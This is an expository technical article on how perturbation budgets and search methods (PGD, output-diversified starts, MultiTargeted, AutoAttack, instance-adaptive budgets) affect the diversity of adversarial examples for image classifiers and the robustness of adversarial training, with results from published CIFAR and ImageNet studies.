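# How perturbation budgets and search methods affect the diversity of adversarial examples

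## Adversarial examples, budgets and the meanings of diversity

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "truck". A change too faint for a person to notice can make a correct answer wrong. Researchers have known of the effect in neural networks for more than a decade, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still treat it as an unsolved problem in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

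The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. A single image usually has many adversarial examples, and both the limit on the change and the search method affect which ones the defender chooses. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the size of the change separately at each pixel, to reduce the harm from training on images whose true class the change may have altered. Some researchers think more varied examples make better training material.

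### The budget and the ε-ball

Suppose a classifier gives an image one score per class, predicts the class with the highest score, and correctly assigns an image x to class c. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for x as a point z that the classifier assigns to a class other than c, that lies within a distance ε of x, and that is a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The budget is ε, and the set of all inputs within ε of x is the ε-ball around x.

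The shape of the ball depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single number in the image, so the ℓ∞ ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the ℓ2 ball is round. An ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel change a little at the same time, while an ℓ2 budget also allows a large change to a few pixels, provided the rest hardly change.

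Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. The usual ℓ∞ budget is ε = 8/255 (some papers write ε = 8 or use the nearly identical 0.031). Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget allows each value to change by up to 8, or about 3% of the range. The usual ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5. The two budgets are on different scales. A change that moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

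These thresholds are conventions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, take them from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball. But it doesn't for every image. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, show a CIFAR-10 bird whose ball at ε = 8 contains images of deer, while other images keep an unmistakable class under much larger changes. They therefore give each training image its own budget ε.

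### Two kinds of search

Nobody can check every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, so finding adversarial examples takes a search. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both attack and training. For an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

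Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the model's weights, which stay fixed during the search. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The gradient ∇ₓL records, for each of the 3,072 values, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus, so that every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, the step size α. Finally Π, the projection, takes any value that has strayed more than ε from the original and moves it back to the edge of the ball. (The search climbs the loss in spite of its name; the descent is on the negative of the loss.)

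The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an older attack that takes a single step of size ε from the original image and needs less computation. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 at ε = 8 and used twenty steps for their hardest test. They began each search at a random point near the image. A random restart repeats the same search from another random point in the ball. The loss has many local peaks, and Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues explain in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) that the random start is meant to keep the search from getting stuck at a poor one.

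PGD searches for the highest loss inside a ball of fixed size. Another family of attacks minimises the size of the change, ‖δ‖, subject to the model misclassifying x + δ. DeepFool does this by projecting the image onto the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the model's prediction changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the sum of the size of the change and a penalty that falls to zero once the prediction is wrong.

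The two goals lead to different examples even for the same image and model. A loss-maximising search has no reason to stop when the answer first goes wrong, so it tends to spend the whole budget and end some way beyond the boundary, and the largest pixel change comes out at about ε for every image. A smallest-change search ends on the boundary or just past it. The length of the change it finds is an estimate of the image's margin, the distance to the nearest boundary, and it varies from image to image. (The estimate can only be too large, because the search may have missed a nearer crossing.)

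An image has a great many distinct adversarial examples, and any one search returns a small selection of them. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) ran a smallest-change search repeatedly on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, requiring each new change to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones. The distance to the decision boundary grew mostly over the first few directions and slowly after that. The changes stayed hard to see past the fiftieth direction for an ordinarily trained network, but became noticeable at about the twentieth for an adversarially trained one. The boundary was usually close along random mixtures of these directions too, though a large share of the mixtures left the range of valid pixel values before reaching it.

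### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which finds the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most for each image. The outer part is ordinary training, which chooses weights θ that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data (E denotes the average). In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current model, then updates the weights on the results as though they were normal training images. The adversarial examples change as the weights change.

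Only the worst point in each ball counts in this formula, so if the search always found it, every other example for that image would be redundant. Any argument for variety therefore depends on the search being imperfect. Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained a network on FGSM examples with a large budget. The attack produced "a very restricted set of adversarial examples", and the network overfitted to them and had no robustness against PGD. PGD examples are both stronger and more varied than FGSM examples, so this comparison doesn't show which property mattered.

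*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduces TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that uses the sum of two terms as its loss. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unchanged image. The second is the difference between the model's outputs on that image and on a perturbed copy, multiplied by a weight 1/λ. The search picks the perturbed copy to make this difference large. Raising the weight from 1 to 6 lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on unchanged images from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%.

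### Measuring robustness

The figures for TRADES are clean and robust accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, in principle, the share that it classifies correctly at every point of the ε-ball. Computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors, and it means little without the name of the attack and the budget. For example, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At ε = 8, its robust accuracy is 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

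The bound can be very loose under gradient masking, where a model resists gradient-based searches because its gradients are misleading, though adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine defences from a single machine-learning conference relied on gradient masking. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three forms: gradients that don't exist or are numerically wrong, gradients that a randomised defence makes noisy, and gradients that explode or vanish over a long computation. One warning sign, which *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes, is that black-box attacks, made without access to the model's internals, succeed where white-box attacks with full access fail.

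The scale of a model's scores alone can cause masking. When the probability of the correct class is very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD stays where it is. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing the model's predictions. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant let PGD work again. The model's robust accuracy was 79.67% against PGD on the cross-entropy loss without this rescaling, and 40.22% against a broader set of attacks.

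Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that a weakness in one search method would not decide the result. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives them all. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a loss that stays the same when the model's scores are rescaled. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients.

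Croce and Hein give two reasons for mixing such different methods. First, one attack can fail badly on a particular model while another works. One defended model had 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy PGD but 0% against two of the other attacks. Second, attacks on the same model can succeed on different images. In one case, the model still classified 20.44% of the images correctly under the best single attack, but only 18.50% under all four together. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one of 49 defended models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. The TRADES model's robust accuracy fell to 53.08%, from the 56.43% originally reported under a 1,000-step PGD.

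RobustBench, the public leaderboard of Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses AutoAttack at the fixed budgets given above. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components and models that run an optimisation at test time, because such defences often defeat the standard attacks without making the model truly robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard's ℓ∞ list, the most robust of which reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ordinary classifier has 99.5% clean accuracy, 12 points above the average of the 98 robust models. Part of this gap comes from older or smaller architectures. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the robust models lose about 7.6 points on average.

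### What "diverse" can mean

Authors who call their adversarial examples diverse do not all mean the same thing.

Within-image diversity is how much the examples for one image differ from each other, and random restarts are the obvious way to look for it. Across-dataset diversity is how much the changes differ from image to image, for instance in size. The per-image budgets of Balaji and colleagues create it by design, since an ambiguous picture gets a small ε and a clear one gets a large ε. Source diversity is variety in the attacks or models that produce the examples. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark for programs that spot faked media, diversity means combining several attacks and several surrogate models, which the attacker uses to prepare examples before trying them on the real target.

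Increasing one of these kinds of diversity doesn't necessarily increase another. For example, a method could give each training image its own budget but still find the same pattern of changes every time it searched on a given image.

Researchers must also choose whether to measure differences at the model's input or at its output. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the ball around each of several images. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the ball would, and the changes were at angles close to 90° to one another, yet the losses were nearly identical. The examples were therefore very diverse in their pixels but hardly diverse in their loss. Another measure is the number of different wrong classes. Paiton and colleagues counted these for the boundaries they found near each image, and in most cases adversarial training increased the number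 close by. It isn't obvious which of these measures should matter for training, and a claim about diversity is hard to assess until its author has picked one.

For within-image diversity the simplest measure is the average pairwise distance. Given n adversarial examples x₁, …, xₙ for one image, take the distance between every pair and average:

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, summing over all pairs i < j

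Perturbations can have a high D without being successful attacks. Uniform random noise in the CIFAR-10 ball at 8/255 has a typical pairwise ℓ2 distance of about 1.42, roughly what Mądry and colleagues' observation implies for PGD end points, but most of that noise does not fool the classifier. D therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of success. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), which concerns attacks on language models, averages the distance between numerical representations of all pairs of valid attack texts and interprets this average together with the attack success rate.

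The average pairwise distance also depends on the budget, in a way that can easily mislead. Write each example as the original image plus a change, xᵢ = x + δᵢ. The original cancels when one example is subtracted from another, so only the changes matter. Now write each change as the budget times a pattern, δᵢ = ε · uᵢ, where uᵢ lies in a ball of radius 1. Then

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ = ε · ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖

for every pair, and D is ε times the average distance between the patterns. If the patterns stay the same, halving ε halves D. Take two changes that use the full budget on all 3,072 values and have opposite signs on exactly half of them. At ε = 8/255 their ℓ2 distance is about 2.46, and at 4/255 it is about 1.23, although the second pair is only a fainter copy of the first.

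Comparisons of diversity across budgets must divide the distances between perturbations by ε. If budgets are set per image, each image's distance must be divided by that image's own ε. Otherwise, a method that enlarges budgets will seem to have found more varied examples when it has only found larger perturbations. A smallest-change search has no fixed budget, so the typical length of its perturbations can be used in place of ε. Angles between perturbations don't need this correction, because shrinking two perturbations equally doesn't change the angle between them. Dividing by ε won't correct distances between model outputs, because a network's output doesn't grow in proportion to the change in its input, so it is safest to compare outputs at a single budget.

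In training, the number and strength of adversarial examples can vary along with their diversity, as can the perturbation size. Suppose a trainer runs PGD ten times per image instead of once. Keeping all ten results gives the model ten times as many examples, and keeping only the worst gives it a stronger one. If robust accuracy then rises, the cause may be the number or strength of the examples rather than their variety. In testing, variety among attacks never makes the result less accurate, because an extra attack can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. In training, variety could do harm, because a model has limited capacity and has to fit every additional kind of example. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up giving the same answer for every image. More variety could therefore help, do harm or have no effect. The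 question for the experiments is whether it improves training when the strength and number of the examples are held fixed.

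## Random restarts and output-diversified starts in a fixed ball

The simplest way to look for within-image diversity is to run PGD many times in the same ε-ball. All the examples then share one budget, so the distances between them need no correction.

### What repeated PGD finds

Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 random restarts on a handful of images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of small greyscale handwritten digits. The restarts ended far apart in pixel space but at nearly the same loss. The loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps, and the final losses had no outliers. Ordinarily trained and adversarially trained networks both showed this pattern, although adversarial training made the final losses much lower.

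The perturbations for one image were nearly at right angles to each other, so they had little more in common than random noise would. In 3,072 dimensions, the angle between two random directions is usually within about 2° of 90°. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two end points, so the end points were separate peaks. Even at the dip, the loss stayed well above the loss at a random point in the ball.

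If every peak is about equally high, then one PGD run should do nearly as well as any other attack that relies on gradients, and a network that withstands PGD should withstand them all. Mądry and colleagues proposed this as a conjecture, and they accepted that there might be isolated higher peaks that random restarts don't find. (Not everyone agrees that PGD's examples are so spread out. The case for adversarial distributional training, a later method, rests partly on the claim that they cluster.)

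Restarts do lower the measured robust accuracy, though. On the MNIST network at ε = 0.3, one run of 40 steps left 93.2% of images correctly classified, and twenty such runs left 90.4%. A single run of 100 steps, an eighth as many steps in total as the twenty runs, left 91.8%. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a similar test on CIFAR-10. An attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered its model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, while 100 steps with 1,000 restarts gave 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 test images. Part of the larger drop probably comes from the choice of images. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack that did better than AutoAttack on every model tested, and that attack left this model at 54.76% on the full test set.

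### Why random starts miss some images

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, use a one-dimensional example to show how a random start can lead a search to the wrong peak. The "image" is a single number, and a linear classifier gives it scores z₀, z₁ and z₂ for three classes, of which class 0 is correct. The search maximises the margin loss, max(z₁, z₂) − z₀, which is positive exactly when the answer is wrong. Moving right raises z₁ − z₀, but not above zero within the ball, whereas moving left raises z₂ − z₀ enough to make it positive.

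The loss is therefore shaped like a V, and only its left arm leads to a misclassification. A run that starts on the right arm climbs to the right edge of the ball and fails. If the bottom of the V is in the middle of the ball, each run has a 50% chance of success, and at least one of two runs succeeds 75% of the time. If the bottom is far enough to the left, that second figure falls to 25%.

The MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues takes the luck out of this. At each restart it picks one wrong class t and maximises

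z_t − z_y

where y is the correct class. The next restart aims at the next wrong class. In the example, the run aimed at class 2 moves left wherever it starts, so two runs always suffice. Gowal and colleagues prove a general version: if the scores are linear functions of the input throughout a convex ball, one run per wrong class is certain to find the worst point. For CIFAR-10 that means nine runs.

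Gowal and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are nearly linear within the ball. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, a carefully tuned PGD with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps reduced accuracy to 44.51%, while MultiTargeted reduced it to 44.05% with the same number of steps. Further restarts hardly improved ordinary PGD, and MultiTargeted with one restart per class was more effective than hundreds of ordinary restarts. On the robust MNIST network, which is less linear, ordinary PGD was slightly more effective, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted.

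These results are compatible with what Mądry and colleagues found using 100,000 restarts. The two attacks differ by only about one CIFAR-10 image in 200, so a study of a handful of images would probably not include such an image.

*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) notes that MultiTargeted takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Gowal and colleagues targeted only the highest-scoring wrong classes, and two were enough to beat ordinary PGD.

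### Output Diversified Sampling

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, vary the starting point instead of the target. They observe that uniformly random starts differ in their pixels but hardly at all in the network's scores. Random noise raises some pixel values and lowers others, and the effects on a score largely cancel, whereas the effects of a change that follows the signs of the gradient add up. If a score were linear and depended equally strongly on all 3,072 values, such a change would move it 96 times as far as typical uniform noise within the same budget.

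Their method, Output Diversified Sampling (ODS), begins by choosing a random direction among the outputs. Let f(x) be the list of C class scores for an image x, and let w be a list of C random weights, each drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The method computes

v(x, f, w) = ∇ₓ( wᵀf(x) ) / ‖ ∇ₓ( wᵀf(x) ) ‖₂

The product wᵀf(x) is a weighted sum of the scores. One draw of w might give "truck" and "frog" positive weights and "cat" a negative one, and another might reverse the signs. The unit vector v is the direction in pixel space that increases this sum fastest.

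To choose a start for an attack within an ℓ∞ budget, the method picks a random point in the ball and then applies

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign( v(xₖ, f, w) ) )

with Π the same projection as in PGD. Tashiro and colleagues normally take two steps with η = ε, which is enough to carry a pixel value from one side of the ball to the other. The weights stay the same for both steps. PGD then runs from the resulting point, and each restart draws new weights. The correct label has no part in choosing the start, so some draws push the image towards its correct class.

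Tashiro and colleagues measured the effect on a robust CIFAR-10 model they had trained. For each of 100 images, they generated ten starts at ε = 8/255 and averaged the pairwise distances between the score lists. The average was 6.41 for ODS, nearly 17 times the 0.38 for uniform starts. Starts generated with two steps of PGD averaged only 0.43, so two gradient steps alone don't create much variety. PGD increases the same loss on every run and tends to push the scores the same way, whereas ODS increases a different weighted sum of the scores each time.

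These distances describe the search's starting points. For the adversarial examples the search ends with, Tashiro and colleagues show only a histogram of final losses for one image. The losses were more spread out after ODS starts than after uniform ones.

### How much the extra variety achieved

Tashiro and colleagues compared the two kinds of start on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, using twenty restarts of twenty steps for each. With uniform starts, all twenty steps were PGD steps, and the network's accuracy under attack was 46.06%. With ODS, they used two steps to choose the start and eighteen for PGD, and the accuracy was 44.45%. ODS lowered accuracy by 1.2 points more than uniform starts on an ImageNet model, but by only 0.1 more on the MNIST network. On CIFAR-10, the 400 steps per image with ODS were slightly more effective than the 180,000 steps of tuned PGD used by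 Gowal and colleagues. ODS starts also helped the Carlini–Wagner attack find smaller changes, with the average ℓ2 length falling from 0.71 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.58 to 1.32 on ImageNet.

A roughly fifteenfold increase in output diversity lowered robust accuracy by less than two points, mainly because robust accuracy counts images rather than adversarial examples. If plain PGD already fools the model on an image, finding more adversarial examples for that image doesn't change the accuracy. Only images on which PGD failed can lower it further, and most of those may have no adversarial example in the ball.

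The strongest attacks on this network suggest how little there was left to find. Gowal and colleagues pooled the results of all their attacks and got 44.03%, and the best result of Tashiro and colleagues was 44.00%. If the true robust accuracy is close to 44%, plain PGD missed about 206 of the 10,000 test images, and the ODS starts caught 161 of them. That is a large effect on a small remainder. (The true figure could still be lower.)

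Adversarial sparsity might show more than robust accuracy does. Olivier and Raj (2022) propose it in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, arguing that robust accuracy ignores how many successful perturbations each image has. Adversarial sparsity measures how hard it is to find a successful perturbation when the direction of the change is restricted.

The result of 44.00% came from a tuned version of the attack, with ten ODS steps and 140 PGD steps in each of twenty restarts. Tashiro and colleagues compared it with the 44.03% they attribute to MultiTargeted, a difference of three images. (Gowal and colleagues report 44.03% for a combination of MultiTargeted and PGD, and 44.05% for MultiTargeted alone.) ODS used 3,000 steps per image, and MultiTargeted used 180,000.

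This comparison probably overstates the advantage of ODS, because Gowal and colleagues ran their attack well beyond the point where extra steps and restarts made much difference. In the equal-compute test, Tashiro and colleagues also used MultiTargeted to choose starts. This reduced the model's accuracy to 44.33%, slightly better than the 44.45% with ODS.

The choice of start can matter far more on other models. Liu and colleagues attacked a range of defended CIFAR-10 models with four restarts of 25 steps, and the table shows the robust accuracy for five of them.

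| Defence | PGD, uniform starts | PGD, ODS starts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 54.02% | 53.31% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial pre-training | 56.43% | 55.32% | 54.92% |
| Feature scattering | 54.63% | 42.91% | 36.62% |
| Interpolation | 66.72% | 49.35% | 36.45% |
| Regularization | 52.77% | 19.73% | 1.35% |

For TRADES and pre-training, uniform starts already give robust accuracy within two percentage points of AutoAttack's. The other three models look robust under plain PGD but much less so under AutoAttack, as expected with gradient masking. ODS starts probably help on these models by moving the search away from the region where gradients are misleading. On the regularization model, however, attacks with ODS starts still failed on 19.73% of images, and AutoAttack succeeded on nearly all of those.

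### Variety or better aim

MultiTargeted starts always push down the score of the correct class, so they cover fewer directions than ODS starts. Variety alone therefore doesn't easily explain their small advantage, which may come from being better aimed.

Liu and colleagues ran ODS attacks with 50 restarts against eleven models and recorded the weights w behind each success. The successful weights were not uniformly distributed, and the bias differed from model to model. Often they lowered the output for the correct class and raised it for the wrong one. On some models, however, they raised the output for the correct class, which Liu and colleagues tentatively attributed to gradient masking.

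Tashiro and colleagues then compared three ways of drawing the weights: uniformly, in line with the recorded bias, and against it. Following the bias restricts two of the ten weights, which makes the directions less varied, but it gave a stronger attack than uniform weights on all eleven models. The gap between following the bias and reversing it was at most about half a percentage point for seven of the models. For the other four, which include the last three in the table, it ranged from 2.6 to 17.1 points. ODS evidently benefits from moving the scores a long way, but some directions help more than others, and more varied directions are not always better. They also found that the first ODS restart was sometimes less effective than the first uniform one, because a random direction can lead the search to a poor local maximum.

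The freer ODS directions clearly outperformed MultiTargeted directions in one setting, the Boundary Attack. This attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, using only the model's predicted labels. Tashiro and colleagues computed ODS directions on other networks and used them in place of the attack's random steps on an ImageNet model. After 10,000 queries, the median ℓ2 change was 0.57 with ODS directions, 2.01 with MultiTargeted directions and 4.30 with random steps. The MultiTargeted version had almost stopped improving after 5,000 queries. Unlike a PGD run, which needs only one good start, a long search of this kind needs many different directions, and always moving away from the original class seems to exhaust the useful ones.

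### From better attacks to training

All of these experiments attack a trained model without updating it. They show that varied starts can find errors that plain PGD misses, but they don't test whether training on the resulting examples would make the model more robust.

The benefit is probably smaller in training. Mądry and colleagues considered it unnecessary to restart PGD several times per batch, because training returns to each image many times and picks a new random start each time. The model is therefore already trained on varied examples of every image, though they differ mostly in their pixels.

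A stronger search can also improve training without any deliberate increase in variety. In one experiment in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), increasing the number of attack steps during training from 4 to 8 raised robust accuracy by 2.59 percentage points. Going from 8 to 10 steps added 0.75 points, and going from 10 to 16 added 0.51.

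*Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2020) applies a method closely related to ODS to single-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Single-step training makes each adversarial example with one FGSM step, usually from a random start. With plain random starts, the model had 45.25% accuracy under PGD and 84.01% on clean images. Adding one output-diversified step before the FGSM step lowered PGD accuracy to 44.05% but raised clean accuracy to 87.19%. Adding two steps gave 45.57% under PGD and 86.40% on clean images.

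In a second version, each search began from the perturbation left over from the previous one. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.37% to 45.26% with one diversified step and to 45.93% with two. The two extra steps roughly doubled the training time in both versions, and Wang and colleagues did not test ordinary PGD with the same number of extra steps. The gains in the second version could therefore come as easily from the additional search as from the more varied starts.

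## Instance adaptive adversarial training: a learned budget for each image

Random restarts and output-diversified starts search for different examples inside a ball of fixed size. Balaji and colleagues kept ordinary PGD but gave each training image its own perturbation budget ε, which they adjusted during training. They aimed to improve clean accuracy rather than variety. Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet, and they suspected that much of this loss came from using the same ε for every image.

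### Why one ε does not suit every image

Training at a fixed ε (budgets in this section are in units of 1/255) teaches the model to predict the same label everywhere in each image's ball, which no sensible model could do for some images. A model that learned to predict "bird" throughout the ball of the CIFAR-10 bird mentioned earlier would misclassify any deer inside it at test time. Those deer do not appear in the training set, so the loss in test accuracy depends on how often real test images fall inside the ball of a training image from another class.

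The fixed budget is too small for images that could change much more and still belong to the same class. Training on these images leaves out larger changes that could make the model more robust.

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the harm of a large ε with two groups of points that a straight line can separate with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training with ε = 1 finds almost the right line. With ε = 4, no line can classify every point correctly under all allowed perturbations, so training sacrifices some points and produces a much worse line.

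Yang and Xu, in *One Size Does NOT Fit All* (2022), derive a similar drop in clean accuracy for two classes whose points form elongated clouds. The boundary with the best clean accuracy depends on the shape of the clouds. In their analysis, adversarial training instead produces the boundary that would suit round clouds, at right angles to the line between the two centres, and clean accuracy generally falls.

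### The algorithm

The ideal budget for an image would be the largest one whose ball contains no image of another class. Nobody knows this radius, so Balaji and colleagues use the current model's mistakes as a guide. Their algorithm stores a budget for every training image and updates it once per epoch (one pass through the training set).

Training starts with a warm-up of five epochs for the smaller CIFAR network and ten for the larger one, with ε = 8 for every image. A new network guesses at random, and its many errors would otherwise shrink the budgets rapidly. After the warm-up, the algorithm does the following for each image:

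1. Run PGD with the stored budget plus a step γ. If the model still gives the correct answer, the candidate budget is the stored budget plus γ.
2. If that attack succeeded, run PGD with the stored budget itself. If the model now gives the correct answer, the candidate is the stored budget.
3. If both attacks succeeded, the candidate is the stored budget minus γ.
4. Move the stored budget a small part of the way to the candidate: ε_new = (1 − β) · ε_old + β · ε_candidate.
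5. Run PGD with the new budget and train on the result. If the model gets even the unchanged image wrong, train on the unchanged image instead.

On CIFAR-10 the step γ is 1.9 and the smoothing constant β is 0.1, so a budget moves by at most 0.19 per epoch. A single lucky or unlucky search therefore has little effect on the budget. A budget needs at least 16 epochs to rise from 8 to 11. The larger network trained for 100 epochs after its warm-up, so none of its budgets could rise above 27.

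The table traces one image over three epochs. The outcomes of the attacks are invented, but γ and β have their real values.

| Epoch | Stored budget | PGD at stored + 1.9 | PGD at stored | Candidate | New budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | fails at 9.90 | not run | 9.90 | 8.19 |
| 2 | 8.19 | succeeds at 10.09 | fails at 8.19 | 8.19 | 8.19 |
| 3 | 8.19 | succeeds at 10.09 | succeeds at 8.19 | 6.29 | 8.00 |

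In the first epoch, for example, the new budget is 0.9 × 8.00 + 0.1 × 9.90 = 8.19. In the third, the model has become weaker around this image, perhaps because it was learning about other images, and the budget returns to 8.00.

An image's budget stops changing when PGD fails at the stored value but succeeds at 1.9 above it. The model then still classifies the attacked training image correctly, though with a higher loss than before the attack. Many of the images used in training are therefore not adversarial examples in the strict sense. They lie just inside the decision boundary, whereas PGD with a fixed ε often produces images well beyond it.

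An image's budget also depends on the model. A small budget means that PGD currently fools the model, which can happen because the image is ambiguous or because the model hasn't yet learned it. This creates a risk of feedback, since an image with a small budget contributes only mild examples and the model may stay weak around it. Balaji and colleagues found that many images with small budgets look ambiguous and turn into another class at ε = 16, while images with large budgets hardly change. They show this with sample pictures and give no count.

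### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Balaji and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and a much larger WideResNet. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The robust accuracies in the table show accuracy against 1,000-step PGD with two restarts at ε = 8.

| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed ε = 8 | Clean, adaptive | Robust, fixed ε = 8 | Robust, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
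| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |

Clean accuracy rose by four to nine points in all four cases. Robust accuracy rose only for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and fell by one to three points in the other three. (Two other tables in the paper list that WideResNet's clean accuracy as 90.67%, with the same robust accuracies.) Even this rise is uncertain, because accuracy was lower with adaptive budgets (58.20%) than with the fixed one (62.77%) when Balaji and colleagues prepared the attack on a separately trained copy of the same kind of model. They did not use AutoAttack, which appeared the following year.

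A smaller fixed ε also raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy. To check whether the adaptive method does more than this, Balaji and colleagues trained models at every fixed budget from 1 to 8 and plotted clean against robust accuracy. The adaptive models achieved a better trade-off between the two than the fixed-budget models on both datasets. Their mean budget settled at about 11, larger than any of the fixed budgets.

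The comparison doesn't show that the budgets alone were responsible. The method also trains on the unchanged image whenever the model misclassifies it, which removes the most difficult images from adversarial training. This could account for part of the gain in clean accuracy, and no experiment separates the two changes.

The warm-up matters more than one would expect from its length. Without it, the CIFAR-10 WideResNet had higher clean accuracy, at 92.62%, but its robust accuracy was only 41.11%. On CIFAR-100, the WideResNet's robust accuracy fell from 24.36% to 13.71%. The starting budgets evidently affect the final model, which would be expected if small budgets tend to be self-reinforcing.

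### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet the fixed budget was 16. To save computation, Balaji and colleagues used a weaker attack to choose the budgets than to make the training examples, and they did not let any budget fall below 4. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50, a mid-sized network, at different test budgets.

| Test ε | Fixed training ε = 16 | Adaptive budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 50.99% | 62.71% |
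| 4 | 50.89% | 61.52% |
| 8 | 49.11% | 54.63% |
| 12 | 44.71% | 39.90% |
| 16 | 35.82% | 22.72% |

The adaptive model is more robust than the fixed model up to ε = 8 and less robust from ε = 12. At ε = 16, its robust accuracy is more than a third lower than the fixed model's. Two larger networks showed the same pattern.

The ImageNet results look much more like an ordinary trade-off than the CIFAR results do. A model trained at a fixed ε of 8 would probably also beat the ε = 16 model at small test budgets and lose to it at large ones, but there are no ImageNet results for a range of fixed training budgets to compare with. The attacks were also comparatively weak, because each had to push the image into a randomly chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong class.

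### Varied sizes, perhaps the same patterns

As training went on, some CIFAR budgets rose well above 8 and others settled below it, so the perturbations became more diverse in size across the dataset.

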